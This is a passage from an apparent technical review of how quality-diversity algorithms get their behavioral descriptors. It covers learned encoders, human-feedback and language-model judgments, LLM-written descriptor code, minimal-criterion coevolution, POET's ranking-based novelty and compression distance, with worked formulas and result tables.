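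How a search chooses parents also affects the training data. AURORA can favor parents that its encoder reconstructs poorly, on the theory that they are surprising. With the six-legged robot, this helped at first, but coverage dropped significantly after 5,000 rounds. Grillotti and Cully suspect that the archive had filled with unusual solutions that made the encoder worse.

Hagg, Berns and colleagues (2021), in *Expressivity of Parameterized and Data-driven Representations in Quality Diversity Search*, asked what happens to solutions unlike anything in the training data. They defined each shape by 16 numbers, which placed eight control points joined by a smooth line, and rendered it as a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. They scored shapes on symmetry about the center. An encoder trained on 512 random shapes supplied the descriptor. One version of the search varied the 16 numbers, and the other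 varied the encoder's code, from which the second half of the network drew the shape. Each version ran ten times, with codes of 8, 16 and 32 numbers.

Searching the 16 numbers gave significantly more varied shapes at every code length, as measured on the pictures themselves. Searching the code gave more symmetrical ones. Retraining the network on the results of the first search narrowed the gap in variety but didn't close it. This may be because the network has trouble drawing unfamiliar shapes. When Hagg and colleagues left certain sizes and rotations out of the training data in a separate test, the network drew them poorly, especially those outside the range it was trained on, but still gave them distinct codes. A learned descriptor can therefore distinguish some new shapes that a learned search space can't produce.

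Hagg and colleagues recommend using the learned code to compare solutions, but searching the explicit parameters wherever those exist. That advice is probably too general for hard control problems, since searching a learned code worked better in the 2026 tests of behavioral foundation models. Hagg's result is still a reason to ask what a learned code cannot express.

A good way to check how the training data affects the descriptor is to reuse one run's encoder unchanged in another run with a different seed, and compare the two archives on axes that neither search used. Another is to train one encoder on random solutions and one on a finished archive, and compare which solutions each encoder treats as the same.

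### Sensors are a weaker specification than axes

Learning a descriptor still reduces how much people specify, even though the seven checks can reveal choices that people still made. Someone who decides to record a puck's path leaves far more open than someone who decides that only its final position matters, because the path contains the final position and much else. The person who chooses the recording has to know where differences might show up, but not which ones will be useful. People with different purposes could agree to film a robot from above even if they couldn't agree on one pair of axes for describing its behavior.

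The archives partly support this. AURORA found more varied tilts and puck paths, and RUDA's archive for the navigation task covered more foot-contact patterns than a search for varied final positions, which did not take into account how the robot got there. But plain averages of the 18 recorded signals, with no encoder, gave more varied foot contact than RUDA did, so some of the variety probably comes from recording many signals rather than from learning.

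AURORA's tests provide no evidence about recordings that miss the difference that matters, because their recordings contained enough information to compute the hand-made descriptors. Recording more is the natural response, and it removes people's purposes from the choice of what to record, but it also leaves more for the encoder to discard. RUDA records 18 signals 30 times each, which makes 540 numbers, and its descriptor keeps ten. With a recording that wide, the unit used for length can determine whether the descriptor reflects the legs more than the body, without anyone deciding which matters more.

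## Taking descriptors from human feedback or from models trained on human data

People can also show which differences matter without writing a formula. Someone who can't explain what makes two photographs of a bear alike can usually pick which of two photographs is more like a third. Several methods build descriptors from such answers, or from models trained on large amounts of human writing and pictures. Watanabe's theorem implies that some differences must weigh more than others, and these methods deliberately take the weights from people.

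### Which two are more alike?

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, show a rater three solutions and ask whether the second or the third is more similar to the first. A program computes a list of features for each solution, and a trained projection turns the list into two numbers, each a weighted sum of the features. These two numbers are the descriptor for MAP-Elites. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the following loss, where the rater has said that solution 2 is closer to solution 1 than solution 3 is:

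$$\mathcal{L}(z_1,z_2,z_3)=\max\left(0,\; m+D(z_1,z_2)-D(z_1,z_3)\right)$$

Here $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are the three descriptors, $D$ is the distance between two of them, and $m$ is a margin that the designer sets. Suppose $m$ is 0.1 and, under the current weights, solution 2 is 0.5 from solution 1 and solution 3 is 0.4 from it. This contradicts the rater, who judged solution 2 more similar to solution 1, and the loss is 0.2. If training changes these distances to 0.3 and 0.6, the loss is zero and this answer no longer affects the weights.

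Such answers can determine how an axis is scaled, which a user would otherwise have to decide. For example, a rater might be asked whether a robot of height 0.2 or one of height 0.75 is more similar to a robot of height 0.5. If distance means difference in height, the robot of height 0.75 is closer (0.25 against 0.3). If it means difference in squared height, the robot of height 0.2 is closer (0.21 against 0.31). By answering, the rater chooses between the two scales, probably without knowing it.

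The first answers are about random solutions, most of which are poor, so they may not describe the differences among good ones. Ding and colleagues therefore train the projection four times, at the start and after 10, 25 and 50 percent of the run, and collect a quarter of the answers each time. The later questions are about solutions from the archive.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar method in the same month, in *Diversity from Human Feedback*. Their raters also see three solutions, but say which two are the most similar and which two are the most different. Two solutions would be too few, because the rater would have to put a number on their similarity, and a larger set would take longer to judge. The training loss treats each answer as the outcome of a contest between two pairs. If a rater finds solutions 1 and 2 the most similar and 1 and 3 the most different, the model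 assigns that answer the probability

$$P=\frac{e^{\lambda s_{12}}}{e^{\lambda s_{12}}+e^{\lambda s_{13}}}$$

where $s_{12}$ and $s_{13}$ are the similarities of the descriptors and $\lambda$ sets how strongly a gap between them counts. With similarities of 0.8 and 0.2, $P$ is 0.65 if $\lambda$ is 1 and 0.95 if $\lambda$ is 5. Training raises the probabilities of the answers that the raters gave.

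The number of answers needed varies a lot. Ding and colleagues used 200 for a maze, 1,000 for a robot arm and 10,000 for pictures. Wang and colleagues used 25,000 triples for simulated walking robots. They also tried 10,000 and 50,000 and found that too few gave poor results. They list the number of questions as a limitation. At five seconds per answer, 1,000 answers take about an hour and a half and 25,000 take about 35 hours.

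### Tests in which a formula played the rater

In the maze, arm and walking experiments, a program answered every question in place of a person. It used the hand-made descriptor, so two arms counted as similar if their grippers ended close together. This makes the results easy to score, but it tests only whether a descriptor that somebody has already written can be recovered from comparisons. It can't show that people judge differences between gaits consistently.

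The table gives the normalized QD-scores Ding and colleagues report on the hand-made grid. The "found" columns include every solution the search found, and the "kept" columns include only those in the final archive. The AURORA row shows the best of four versions in each column.

| Descriptor | Arm, found | Arm, kept | Maze, found | Maze, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURORA, learned without answers | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |
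| Answers about random solutions only | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| Answers throughout the run | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| Hand-made | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |

For the arm, the advantage over AURORA is large. In the maze, the search that received answers throughout found almost as many good solutions as the search with the hand-made descriptor. However, its archive kept only about half of that score, no more than AURORA's did, so the answers would have been of little benefit to someone who received only the archive.

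The features also made the task easier. For the arm, they were the sines and cosines of the summed joint angles, and the gripper's position is a weighted sum of these. For the maze, they were the robot's position at every step, including the last. In both cases, the projection could represent the hand-made descriptor exactly, so whoever picked the features had already specified much of the descriptor, and the answers were needed only to find the right weights.

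Wang and colleagues tackled a harder problem, because their network had to work from whole recordings of a robot's movement. Their artificial rater compared how often each foot touched the ground. The agreement columns show how often the learned descriptor correctly identified both the most similar and the most different pair. Random guessing would get both right one time in six, or 16.7 percent. The QD-scores are in thousands and are calculated on the foot-contact grid.

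| Robot | Agreement, autoencoder | Agreement, Wang's method | QD-score, autoencoder | QD-score, Wang's method | QD-score, hand-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 17.1% | 56.3% | 749 | 853 | 2,550 |
| Walker2D | 24.6% | 65.5% | 210 | 354 | 700 |
| Ant | 36.5% | 71.9% | 26 | 279 | 797 |
| Humanoid | 25.1% | 31.2% | 289 | 350 | 725 |

The rater's answers helped on every robot, but the hand-made descriptor still scored two to three times as high, even though the rater never made a mistake. Agreement with the rater also did not reliably predict the score. On HalfCheetah, a stripped-down version of the method agreed with the rater only 34.7 percent of the time and scored 1,368. Wang and colleagues report that their loss did better overall than Ding's, though Ding's gave the higher QD-score on one of the four robots. Their comparison changes only the loss and leaves out Ding's repeated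 training.

### Pictures, and raters at one remove

Ding and colleagues used human judgments indirectly for pictures. The image generator Stable Diffusion produced pictures for a text prompt, and MAP-Elites varied the generator's numerical input. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and text from the internet, measured performance by scoring how well each picture fitted the prompt. The 10,000 answers came from DreamSim, a model other researchers had trained on about 20,000 triples of synthetic images with human labels.

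They compared the resulting collections with a baseline of random pictures selected for their CLIP scores. The average distance between pictures was 0.52 for their method and 0.41 for the baseline, at similar CLIP scores. This result is partly circular, because DreamSim both measured the distance and supplied the training answers. The user study is better evidence. Fifty people judged the results for each of 100 prompts without knowing which method had produced which set. They found the new method's pictures more diverse in 67 percent of cases and the baseline's in 25 percent, and they preferred the new method's pictures in 58 percent of cases and the baseline's in 32 percent. However, the baseline selected pictures only for fit to the prompt, so it is a weak comparison for diversity.

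The new method did less well on two prompts. For "an image of urban downtown", the search found day and night scenes but little other visible variety, most likely because DreamSim doesn't generalize well to different cityscapes. For an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, most users saw more diversity in the new method's pictures, but more than half preferred the less diverse set.

Ding and colleagues also flipped some of the artificial answers for the robot arm at random. With 5 percent flipped, the score of the kept solutions hardly changed (55.6 against 56.4). With 20 percent flipped, it fell to 35.4, still above AURORA's. Random flips simulate error by raters but not bias, although the paper describes them as simulating bias or error. Biased raters repeat the same mistake, such as always attending to color and never to shape. Such mistakes don't average out over many answers, and this one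 could remove shape from the descriptor altogether.

### Naming the axes in words

An earlier approach borrowed categories that people had already drawn up. *Innovation Engines* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2015) used the classes of an image-recognition network as the cells of the archive, so a picture competed with others in its class. The classes were not designed for this search, but they still determined which distinctions it made. Two very different pictures of the same kind of object competed for one cell, and a striking picture that resembled no class had no cell of its own.

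In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) let the user name the axes in ordinary language. Their algorithm is MAP-Elites with a language model that writes a new text after reading a few from the archive, answers a yes/no question about the text's quality, and answers a question about its kind, such as whether its sentiment is positive or negative. The score on each axis comes from the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to one answer rather than the other, so a text can fall anywhere between the two extremes.

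The tests covered opinions about eating vegetables and short stories about a spy and a politician. The stories varied in genre (romance to horror), ending (happy to tragic), or both. In five runs of 2,000 iterations each, the method had significantly higher QD-scores than the four baselines, which included repeated use of one fixed prompt and a search for quality alone. But the same language model had assigned the quality ratings and the positions on the axes. In a blind study, human ratings gave the method about the same QD-score as the fixed prompt, 0.772 against 0.767, and a lower average quality, 3.9 against 4.1. The raters, who were co-authors and colleagues, agreed with the model about a text's category 83 percent of the time and with each other 80 percent of the time.

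In a third test, GPT-4 wrote and judged poems in a grid of five genres and five tones. The search reached a QD-score of 130, compared with 76 for 200 poems written without guidance. It still left some cells empty, including some for limericks, until the researchers told the model which genre and tone to aim for. That version did about as well as asking GPT-4 for a good poem in a randomly chosen genre and tone. When the cells already have names and the model can follow instructions, a search adds little to the score, although Bradley and colleagues value how rewritten poems keep some of the parent's imagery.

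People specified a great deal in Bradley and colleagues' method. They chose the axes, the wording of the questions and three starting examples per task. They also made the cells narrower toward the ends of each axis because cells of equal width didn't match how people perceive the changes. The researchers say the method won't explore an axis that nobody has named, such as first-person versus third-person narration.

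They also tested a narrow axis, whether the spy or the politician was the hero. Many stories focused on the hero and neglected the interaction between the two characters, which a writer would naturally care about. The axis rewarded stories at either extreme, and developing only one character is an easy way to get there. A person reading the axis's name would probably not have predicted this.

The quality score mostly agreed with human ratings, but the correlation dropped for scores between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the search had found phrasings that the model scores higher than people would.

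### Asking a model what is interesting

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) relies on a broader judgment. It chooses tasks for an agent, a program that learns by trial and reward. It has to decide which new tasks are different enough to be worth practicing, though it isn't quality-diversity search in the strict sense. Zhang and colleagues argue that every formula for novelty or interestingness so far has led to pathologies once a program optimized it, because programs find many superficially new but trivial solutions. For example, an agent could keep rearranging silverware in slightly new ways forever. People recognize such tasks as dull even if they can't define dullness, and a language model trained on their writing may have learned to recognize them too.

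The system measures learning progress, which is how quickly the agent's success rate on a task is changing. It then asks a language model which candidate tasks are interesting. The prompt describes the environment, lists the candidate tasks and the tasks the agent already does well, and includes worked examples of such choices. If the model labels a task boring, the system divides that task's chance of selection by 1,000.

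The main test used a simplified version of Minecraft. The researchers labeled 15 tasks as interesting, added 90 boring ones, such as collecting two to ten pieces of wood instead of one, and mixed in 1,023 that the agent could never complete. They ran each method ten times.

| How the system chose tasks | Tasks learned | Of the 15 interesting ones |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
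| By learning progress and the model's judgment | 82 | 14 |

Replacing the language model with an ideal judge made almost no difference. In a simulated kitchen with unlimited possible tasks, GPT-4 proposed the tasks and wrote the code that checked for success. The agent learned 13 tasks, compared with 2 when it used learning progress to choose among random tasks and none when it trained on random tasks alone.

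The Minecraft results show that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could recognize the kinds of dull tasks that the researchers had constructed, which were repeats and, in further tests, compounds and synonyms. These are easy cases, but someone with a different purpose could disagree even about them, since a player who wants to build a house needs ten pieces of wood. Calling a task "interesting" leaves out whom it interests, much as calling two bags "similar" in Goodman's example leaves out how they are alike.

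In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add a second check after the model has invented a task and written the code for its environment. The system retrieves a fixed number of the most similar tasks from the archive, and a model judges whether the new task is interesting compared with them, for instance because it is novel, surprising or worthwhile. They explain that the whole archive is too long for the model to read at once, and that judging an idea is often easier than having a good one. But retrieving the most similar tasks requires a measure of similarity, and if that measure overlooks a relevant earlier task, the judging model never receives it.

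### Novelty as an image model measures it

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, need neither questions nor named axes. They search for simulated worlds, such as Lenia's moving patterns or Boids, in which simple bird-like objects steer by their neighbors. CLIP turns a picture of each world into a list of numbers, $v(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the world's settings. The search looks for a set of worlds that are each unlike their nearest neighbor:

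$$\{\theta_0^*,\dots,\theta_n^*\}=\arg\min\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\max_{\theta'\neq\theta}\left\langle v(\theta), v(\theta')\right\rangle\right]$$

The angle brackets stand for the similarity of two pictures. Suppose worlds A and B have a similarity of 0.9, A and C of 0.4, and B and C of 0.5. The highest similarity to another world is 0.9 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.5 for C, which averages 0.77. If the search replaces B with a world D that has a similarity of 0.6 to A and 0.5 to C, the average falls to 0.57, so the program selects the second set without using any performance measure.

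In Boids, the search rediscovered flocking and also found worlds in which the objects snake, circle or form groups. In Lenia, it found many patterns that look like cells and bacteria under a microscope. A related score measures how long a world keeps producing pictures unlike its earlier ones. Kumar and colleagues computed it for all 262,144 worlds in a family of cellular automata, which are grids whose cells switch on and off depending on their neighbors. Conway's Game of Life, long famous for its variety, ranked in the top 5 percent. This gives the score some support, although the top 5 percent contains about 13,000 worlds.

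Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of open-endedness moves its subjectivity into the representation, which "embodies the observer". They also tried replacing CLIP with DINOv2, an image model trained without text, or with raw pixels. CLIP seemed slightly better than DINOv2 at producing diversity that looks meaningful to people, and both were clearly better than pixels. They judged this by eye, but it suggests that captions matter less than exposure to many natural pictures. The method compares still images, so it can miss differences in movement that do not show in a frame, as could the earlier Lenia searches of Etcheverry and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues suggest extending it with video models.

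### A language model that writes the descriptor

The newest method goes back to formulas but has a language model write them. In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026) start from a one-sentence task description, such as "grasp the mug", and GPT-4o writes all the functions that an expert would otherwise write.

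1. It writes one success condition, which checks whether the robot has done the task.
2. It writes three performance measures.
3. It proposes four moments in a trial that might matter, such as the first contact between gripper and object.
4. It proposes four quantities to measure, with code for each.
5. The program combines every moment with every quantity, which gives 16 descriptors.
6. Three short searches, one per performance measure, run with all 16 descriptors, and the measure that yields the most successes goes on to the full run.

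The search keeps a separate grid for each descriptor, as MAP-Elites did with two descriptors in the mazes of *Quality Diversity*.

According to the prompts, a descriptor should "promote different approaches and encourage exploration" and needn't measure performance. It should use "simple and interesting physical quantities, such as gripper or object position", each with two to five numbers. The prompts also include advice to keep all three coordinates of a position and a list of the readings available from the simulator. The instructions aren't specific to the mug or any other task, but they contain general advice from people who know what tends to work in robot manipulation.

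For the mug, the model chose the first step, the first contact between gripper and mug, the moment the mug leaves the table, and the last step. Its four quantities were the gripper's position, the gripper's orientation, the mug's position, and two yes/no values for whether the gripper touches the mug and the mug touches the floor. One of the 16 combinations, the gripper's position at first contact, is the descriptor that the researchers had written by hand for this task. Others can't distinguish much between trials, such as the mug's position at the first step, which is presumably almost the same in every trial.

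The table shows how many different successful solutions each search found on the hand-made grid, averaged over five runs. In the "single descriptor" column, the language model wrote one descriptor, one performance measure and one success condition.

| Task | Hand-made descriptor | Search with hand-made functions | Model-written, single descriptor | Model-written, 16 descriptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
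| Grasp the mug | Gripper position at first contact | 5.8 | 140.5 | 375.5 |
| Open the drawer by 10 cm | Gripper position at the start | 113.2 | 97.0 | 334.4 |
| Turn on the hot water | How far the tap is open at the end | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Slide the mug by 5 cm | Mug position at the end | 109.8 | 137.6 | 140.6 |

Garrabé and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing describing descriptors from driving ones. A describing descriptor captures the differences that a user cares about, but few early solutions succeed, so its grid stays nearly empty and supplies few parents for the search. A driving descriptor's grid fills quickly and supplies more. *Quality Diversity* found something similar in its mazes, where searching for varied positions gave a better collection of varied directions. Garrabé and colleagues expect that the hand-made descriptor would win on its own grid in runs longer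 than their 50 generations.

The experiment can't separate the effect of who wrote the descriptors from the effect of how many there were. A search with 16 hand-written descriptors would have separated them, but Garrabé and colleagues left it out because there is no established way to design such a search. With a single descriptor, the model-written version did much better than the hand-written one on one task, moderately better on another, equally well on the third and slightly worse on the fourth. Results also varied widely between runs. The mug result of 375.5, for example, had a standard deviation of 180.

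People also fixed the form of every solution. The gripper starts within a 20-centimeter cube around the object, points downward, closes, and moves in a straight line that never goes down. Every search on these tasks therefore covered only simple variations on grabbing and pulling, whatever the descriptors.

### What the methods take from people

| Method | What people supplied | What a user can inspect |
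|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, pictures | Labels on about 20,000 image triples, through a model | The labels, but the two axes have no names |
| Wang and colleagues | A foot-contact formula that stood in for raters | The formula in these tests, the answers in real use |
| *Innovation Engines* | The classes of an image-recognition network | The list of classes |
| Bradley and colleagues | Named axes, cell boundaries, examples and the model's training text | The questions, but not why a text gets its score |
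| Zhang and colleagues | A prompt with examples and the model's training text | Each verdict on a task |
| Kumar and colleagues | Pictures and text from the internet | The resulting worlds |
| Garrabé and colleagues | One sentence per task, general advice, a list of readings and the model's training text | The code of every descriptor |

The case for human notions of difference is strongest when a person will look at the archive. Nobody has a formula for the difference between two poems, and an encoder trained only on a search's own results learns whichever variation is common there. Ding and colleagues make this argument against AURORA, and Kumar and colleagues make a similar one about encoders trained only on pictures from one simulation.

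I think descriptors that come from CLIP are harder to check than a formula, but descriptors that a model writes as code mostly aren't. When a descriptor is a formula, such as the share of time each leg touches the ground, anyone can read it and ask what it leaves out. Nobody can read CLIP's weights to find out whether it separates two patterns by shape or by their resemblance to common photographs. Garrabé and colleagues' 16 functions are as easy to read as any expert's, and easier than AURORA's learned codes. Readers still can't see why the model proposed these functions and not others, but the same is true of human experts, who seldom list the alternatives.

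A readable axis can also have unexpected effects. The axis with the heroic spy had a clear name, but its effect became visible only in the finished stories. The most useful check is therefore to run the search again with a different source of judgments and score each archive on the other's axes, as in the tests of hand-made descriptors. Kumar and colleagues come closest to this by swapping image models. None of these experiments compares archives built from the answers of two different groups of people, and Wang and colleagues leave differences between raters to future work. Ding and colleagues justify diversity partly by the need to serve individual rather than average preferences, but they learn the axes in their picture experiment from one pooled set of labels.

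Using several models may help less than it seems. Bradley and colleagues suggest an ensemble of judges, hoping that the judges' blind spots are uncorrelated. Kumar and colleagues cite a hypothesis that large models are converging on similar representations of the world. If they are, the choice of model matters less, but the models will also tend to miss the same differences.

Human judgments of similarity are a less obvious basis for descriptors when the archive is meant for a physical task. Whether two gaits look alike to people may have little to do with whether they still work after a leg breaks. Wang and colleagues mention damage recovery as the purpose of varied foot contact, but they measured only how well their archives filled the foot-contact grid, not whether a damaged robot could use them.

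## Searching for variety without a descriptor

A few methods use no descriptor, or claim to need no task-specific one. They get variety from a condition that every candidate must meet, from how agents rank, or from comparing raw recordings of behavior. No person has to judge which behaviors look alike, so doubts about whether such judgments suit physical tasks don't apply.

### A condition in place of a measure

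Novelty search explicitly rewards difference, but Brant and Stanley (2017) point out in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* that nature does not. A creature only has to survive long enough to reproduce, and this one constraint has led to more variety and complexity than any algorithm has produced. They borrow the idea of a minimal criterion, a condition that a candidate either meets or fails.

Their method uses two populations, one of mazes and one of neural networks that steer an agent through them. An agent passes if it solves at least one maze in the current population, and a maze passes if at least one agent solves it.

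1. Start with a few mazes and agents that already meet the conditions. If no agent could solve any maze, nothing would ever reproduce.
2. Copy members of both populations with random changes.
3. Try the new agents on the existing mazes, and the existing agents on the new mazes.
4. Keep every newcomer that passes and discard the rest.
5. Drop old members when a population is full, and return to step 2.

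In a hypothetical example, agent A solves mazes 1 and 2, agent B solves only maze 2, agent C solves no maze, and no agent solves maze 3. The search removes agent C and maze 3. It keeps both A and B, and A gets no extra credit for solving twice as many mazes.

In a single run, Brant and Stanley obtained a broad range of maze layouts and successful routes, and the mazes became more complex. The method kept no archive of past behaviors. Later versions let the mazes grow without limit, and another experiment evolved robot bodies together with their controllers.

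The conditions don't require this variety, since a population of nearly identical easy mazes would also meet them. The early method therefore kept the populations varied by comparing genetic distance, or how much the codes of two candidates differ. A later version instead limited resources so that each maze could support only so many agents, which is closer to how crowded niches limit newcomers in nature.

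The method also gives up most of the pressure toward quality. An agent that barely gets through a maze counts as much as one that takes the shortest route. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), which Stanley wrote with Rui Wang, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune, argues that nothing improves an agent once it has solved a maze, and that complexity can grow only through drift.

People still set a goal, which was getting through the maze. It specifies less than a descriptor would, because it leaves open which mazes the agents should solve and how. Brant and Stanley also had to name what varied to report variety, and they picked out layouts and routes afterwards.

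### New if it changes the order

POET, a 2019 algorithm, also coevolves problems and solutions, but it trains the solutions too. Each problem is an obstacle course for a simulated two-legged walker, and POET trains a separate agent on each course. From time to time, it makes randomly changed copies of some courses, discards those that are too easy or too hard for the existing agents, and adds the most novel of the rest. It also tests whether an agent trained on one course does better on another than that course's own agent, and if so, copies it there.

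The original POET measured novelty with the same hand-picked numbers that defined a course, such as stump height, gap width and roughness, which amounted to a descriptor for environments. *Enhanced POET* (Rui Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced this with a comparison of how agents rank. A new course counts as different if it changes which agents do well.

1. Run every agent, current and archived, on the new course and list the scores.
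2. Clip scores that are very low or very high, because they show only that an agent fails outright or has nothing left to learn.
3. Replace the scores with ranks, spread evenly from −0.5 for the worst agent to 0.5 for the best.
4. Measure the straight-line distance from this list to the lists of other courses. The novelty of the course is its average distance to the five nearest.

The next table shows invented scores for three agents, based on an example from Wang and colleagues. An agent that walks with one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground but can step over stumps.

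| Agent | Score on flat ground | Rank value | Score among stumps | Rank value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps one leg raised | 120 | −0.5 | 210 | 0.5 |
| Fast walker | 290 | 0.5 | 90 | −0.5 |
| Slow walker | 240 | 0 | 130 | 0 |

The distance between the two courses is $\sqrt{1^2+1^2+0^2}\approx 1.41$, the largest possible with three agents. On a third course, with rough ground, the three agents score 80, 220 and 190. Their order is the same as on flat ground, so the distance between the flat and rough courses is 0. The rough course therefore counts as a copy, although it looks different and every agent scores lower on it. It would count as new if the population included a fourth agent that did badly on flat ground and very well on rough ground.

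Strictly speaking, this is still a descriptor, since it is a list of numbers the program uses to tell environments apart. But its axes are agents that the search produced, not features that a person chose, so what counts as "different" changes as the agents change, much as it does when AURORA retrains its encoder.

Wang and colleagues call the measure completely independent of domain-specific information. That is true of the ranking but not of the scores that go into it. The walker earns 130 points per unit of forward movement, loses points for tilting its body and using its motors, and loses 100 points if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the right-hand end with at least 230 points. If the reward had mostly been for saving energy, the agent with the raised leg might have come last on both courses, and then stumps would not have counted as a new kind of problem. *Watts* (2022), which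 presents software for such experiments, describes minimal criteria as task-agnostic alternatives to a performance measure. POET, however, filters new courses by a range of scores on this one walking task.

### What the ranking measure achieved

Wang and colleagues first replaced the novelty measure but kept the original courses. The ranking measure led to the same diversity and difficulty as the hand-made one but needed 82.4 percent more computation. The researchers judged diversity and difficulty by stump height, gap width and roughness, which favored the hand-made measure, so matching it is a good result.

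They then had POET build its courses with a small neural network, which takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. The network can grow during the run. There is no obvious hand-made measure of the distance between two such landscapes, so the ranking measure made this encoding usable.

The team measured progress by counting the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for any agent so far and that some agent eventually solved. In the original POET, the count leveled off after about 20,000 rounds. In the enhanced version, it rose almost in a straight line through 60,000 rounds, slowing slightly after 30,000. The team ran each version five times, and one enhanced run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

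The count is weak evidence that the novelty measure was responsible, because the two versions also differed in the encoding and in the rule for copying agents between courses. Wang and colleagues attribute the original's stagnation to its encoding, which offered only a few types of obstacle. By choosing which courses were possible, people also determined how long the search stayed productive.

To test whether the courses posed real problems, the team trained new agents directly on 15 of them, taken from the early, middle and late parts of five runs, with the same amount of computation as POET. They also tried a hand-made curriculum that started on flat ground and changed the terrain toward the target course in steps of 2 percent. Both methods solved early courses but did significantly worse than POET on the middle and late ones, and direct training solved none of the late ones. POET had evidently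 found useful intermediate problems that nobody had specified.

The evidence for variety is less direct, because the 12 published sample landscapes were selected using the ranking measure itself, by repeatedly adding the course farthest from those already chosen. The pictures show that the measure separates courses that look different to a person, but not which differences it misses.

Wang and colleagues say that the new encoding can in theory express any landscape, but it allows only one height per position. This rules out overhangs, tunnels and moving obstacles, so these courses can't produce a robot that crawls under things. The team expects the search to stop producing anything new eventually, and attributes this to the world of obstacle courses, not to the algorithm. Stanley, Lehman and Lisa Soros had earlier written in O'Reilly's *Open-endedness* that even evolutionary algorithms built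 for divergence exhaust their search space fairly soon. Similarly, in the mathematical model of technology in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (2025), open-ended growth appears only if the search space itself keeps expanding.

### Comparing recordings by compressing them

Gomez (2009), in *Sustaining diversity using behavioral information distance*, argues that a controller's code and structure are poor guides to how it will act, and so compares the recordings of what controllers did. He uses normalized compression distance, which relies on an ordinary file-compression program. Such a program shortens a file by storing repeated patterns once. If two recordings have a lot in common, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one of them:

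$$\mathrm{NCD}(x,y)=\frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}$$

Here $C(x)$ is the compressed size of recording $x$, and $xy$ is recordings $x$ and $y$ joined end to end. If two recordings compress to 100 and 120 bytes and the joined file compresses to 130, the distance is $(130-100)/120=0.25$. If the joined file compresses to 215 bytes instead, the distance is 0.96, and the recordings share almost nothing.

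This measure can detect differences that a short descriptor leaves out. For example, it can distinguish hopping from walking even when each foot spends the same share of time on the ground in both gaits. The raw contact recordings of the two gaits repeat different patterns, and a file that joins the recordings has to store both patterns.

In one small test from 2009, Gomez's measure did better than four others, including comparisons of the controllers' code. The test used a standard problem called Tartarus, where an agent that sees only the squares around it pushes blocks to the edge of a small board. AutoQD is a more recent, related method that compares policies by the states and actions they visit.

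In theory, compression is the most neutral way of weighting differences in this literature. The ideal formula uses the length of the shortest program that could produce each recording. Translating every recording into another vocabulary, say from "right foot down" to "the feet match", changes those lengths by no more than the fixed length of a translation program, which hardly matters if the recordings are long. Watanabe's theorem still applies, because features that take only a short program to specify weigh more than others, but the weights don't depend on anyone's purpose. However, no program can compute the ideal formula. Practical compressors detect only certain regularities, so the choice of vocabulary matters again.

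Whatever the recorder leaves out is lost, as with any encoder, and what it includes can distort the distance. If the two similar recordings above also contained readings from a noisy sensor, adding 400 bytes of incompressible data to each, their sizes would become 500 and 520 bytes and the joined file would take 930. The distance would rise from 0.25 to 0.83, even though the robots behaved exactly as before. Rounding the noisy readings would mostly fix this, but someone studying tremor would not want to round them.

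The length of the recordings also distorts the comparison. A robot that walks well for 950 steps and then falls has nearly the same recording as one that never falls, so the distance between them is small. But for most downstream tasks, whether the robot falls matters more than any other difference.

### Who made the remaining choices

The three questions from the discussion of Watanabe's theorem apply here as they did to formulas and encoders.

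| Choice | Who or what made it | Would another purpose change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Getting through a maze as the condition | Brant and Stanley | Yes, for instance if agents should explore the maze and not leave it |
| Solving one maze and not three | Brant and Stanley | Perhaps, since it sets how strict the condition is |
| The reward behind POET's scores | People, for a standard walking benchmark that Wang and colleagues adapted | Yes, if energy mattered more than distance |
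| The agents that rank the courses | The search | Only through the reward and the walker's body |
| One ground height per position | Wang and colleagues | Yes, if the robot should learn to crawl under things |
| The recorded signals and their precision | Whoever sets up the recording | Yes |
| The compression program | Whoever runs the comparison | Rarely, though it can change the result |

Some of these choices are almost just limits of the simulated world. A simulator has to represent the ground somehow, and the simplest way is to give every position a height. But people with other purposes would have built a different world, and would hardly have needed to think about it. The reward, by contrast, explicitly defines the walker's purpose.

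### Survival as the judge

Natural evolution is the best evidence that nobody has to specify which differences count. The textbook chapter *Open-ended Neuroevolution* describes it as having no goal and finding solutions as challenges and opportunities come up. Nobody decided how much color should matter, but it matters to a moth if birds hunt it by sight, and much less to a fish in a dark cave.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes minimal criteria as the computational version of this, a threshold between viable and not viable that gives the search no gradient and no supervision. That describes the mechanism fairly, but in nature the threshold follows from the rest of the world. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) treats Earth's condition for reproduction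 as one point on a vast spectrum. In the paper's artificial world, Chromaria, creatures must match colors to reproduce, and the researchers can make the matching harder or easier.

Leaving out the condition for reproduction does not seem to work either. In *Open-endedness induced through a predator-prey scenario using modular robots* (2023), simulated predators and prey evolved without any explicit selection mechanism, but open-ended evolution appeared only when the researchers required robots to perform a specific behavior before reproducing. The researchers had also evolved the robots' ability to move beforehand.

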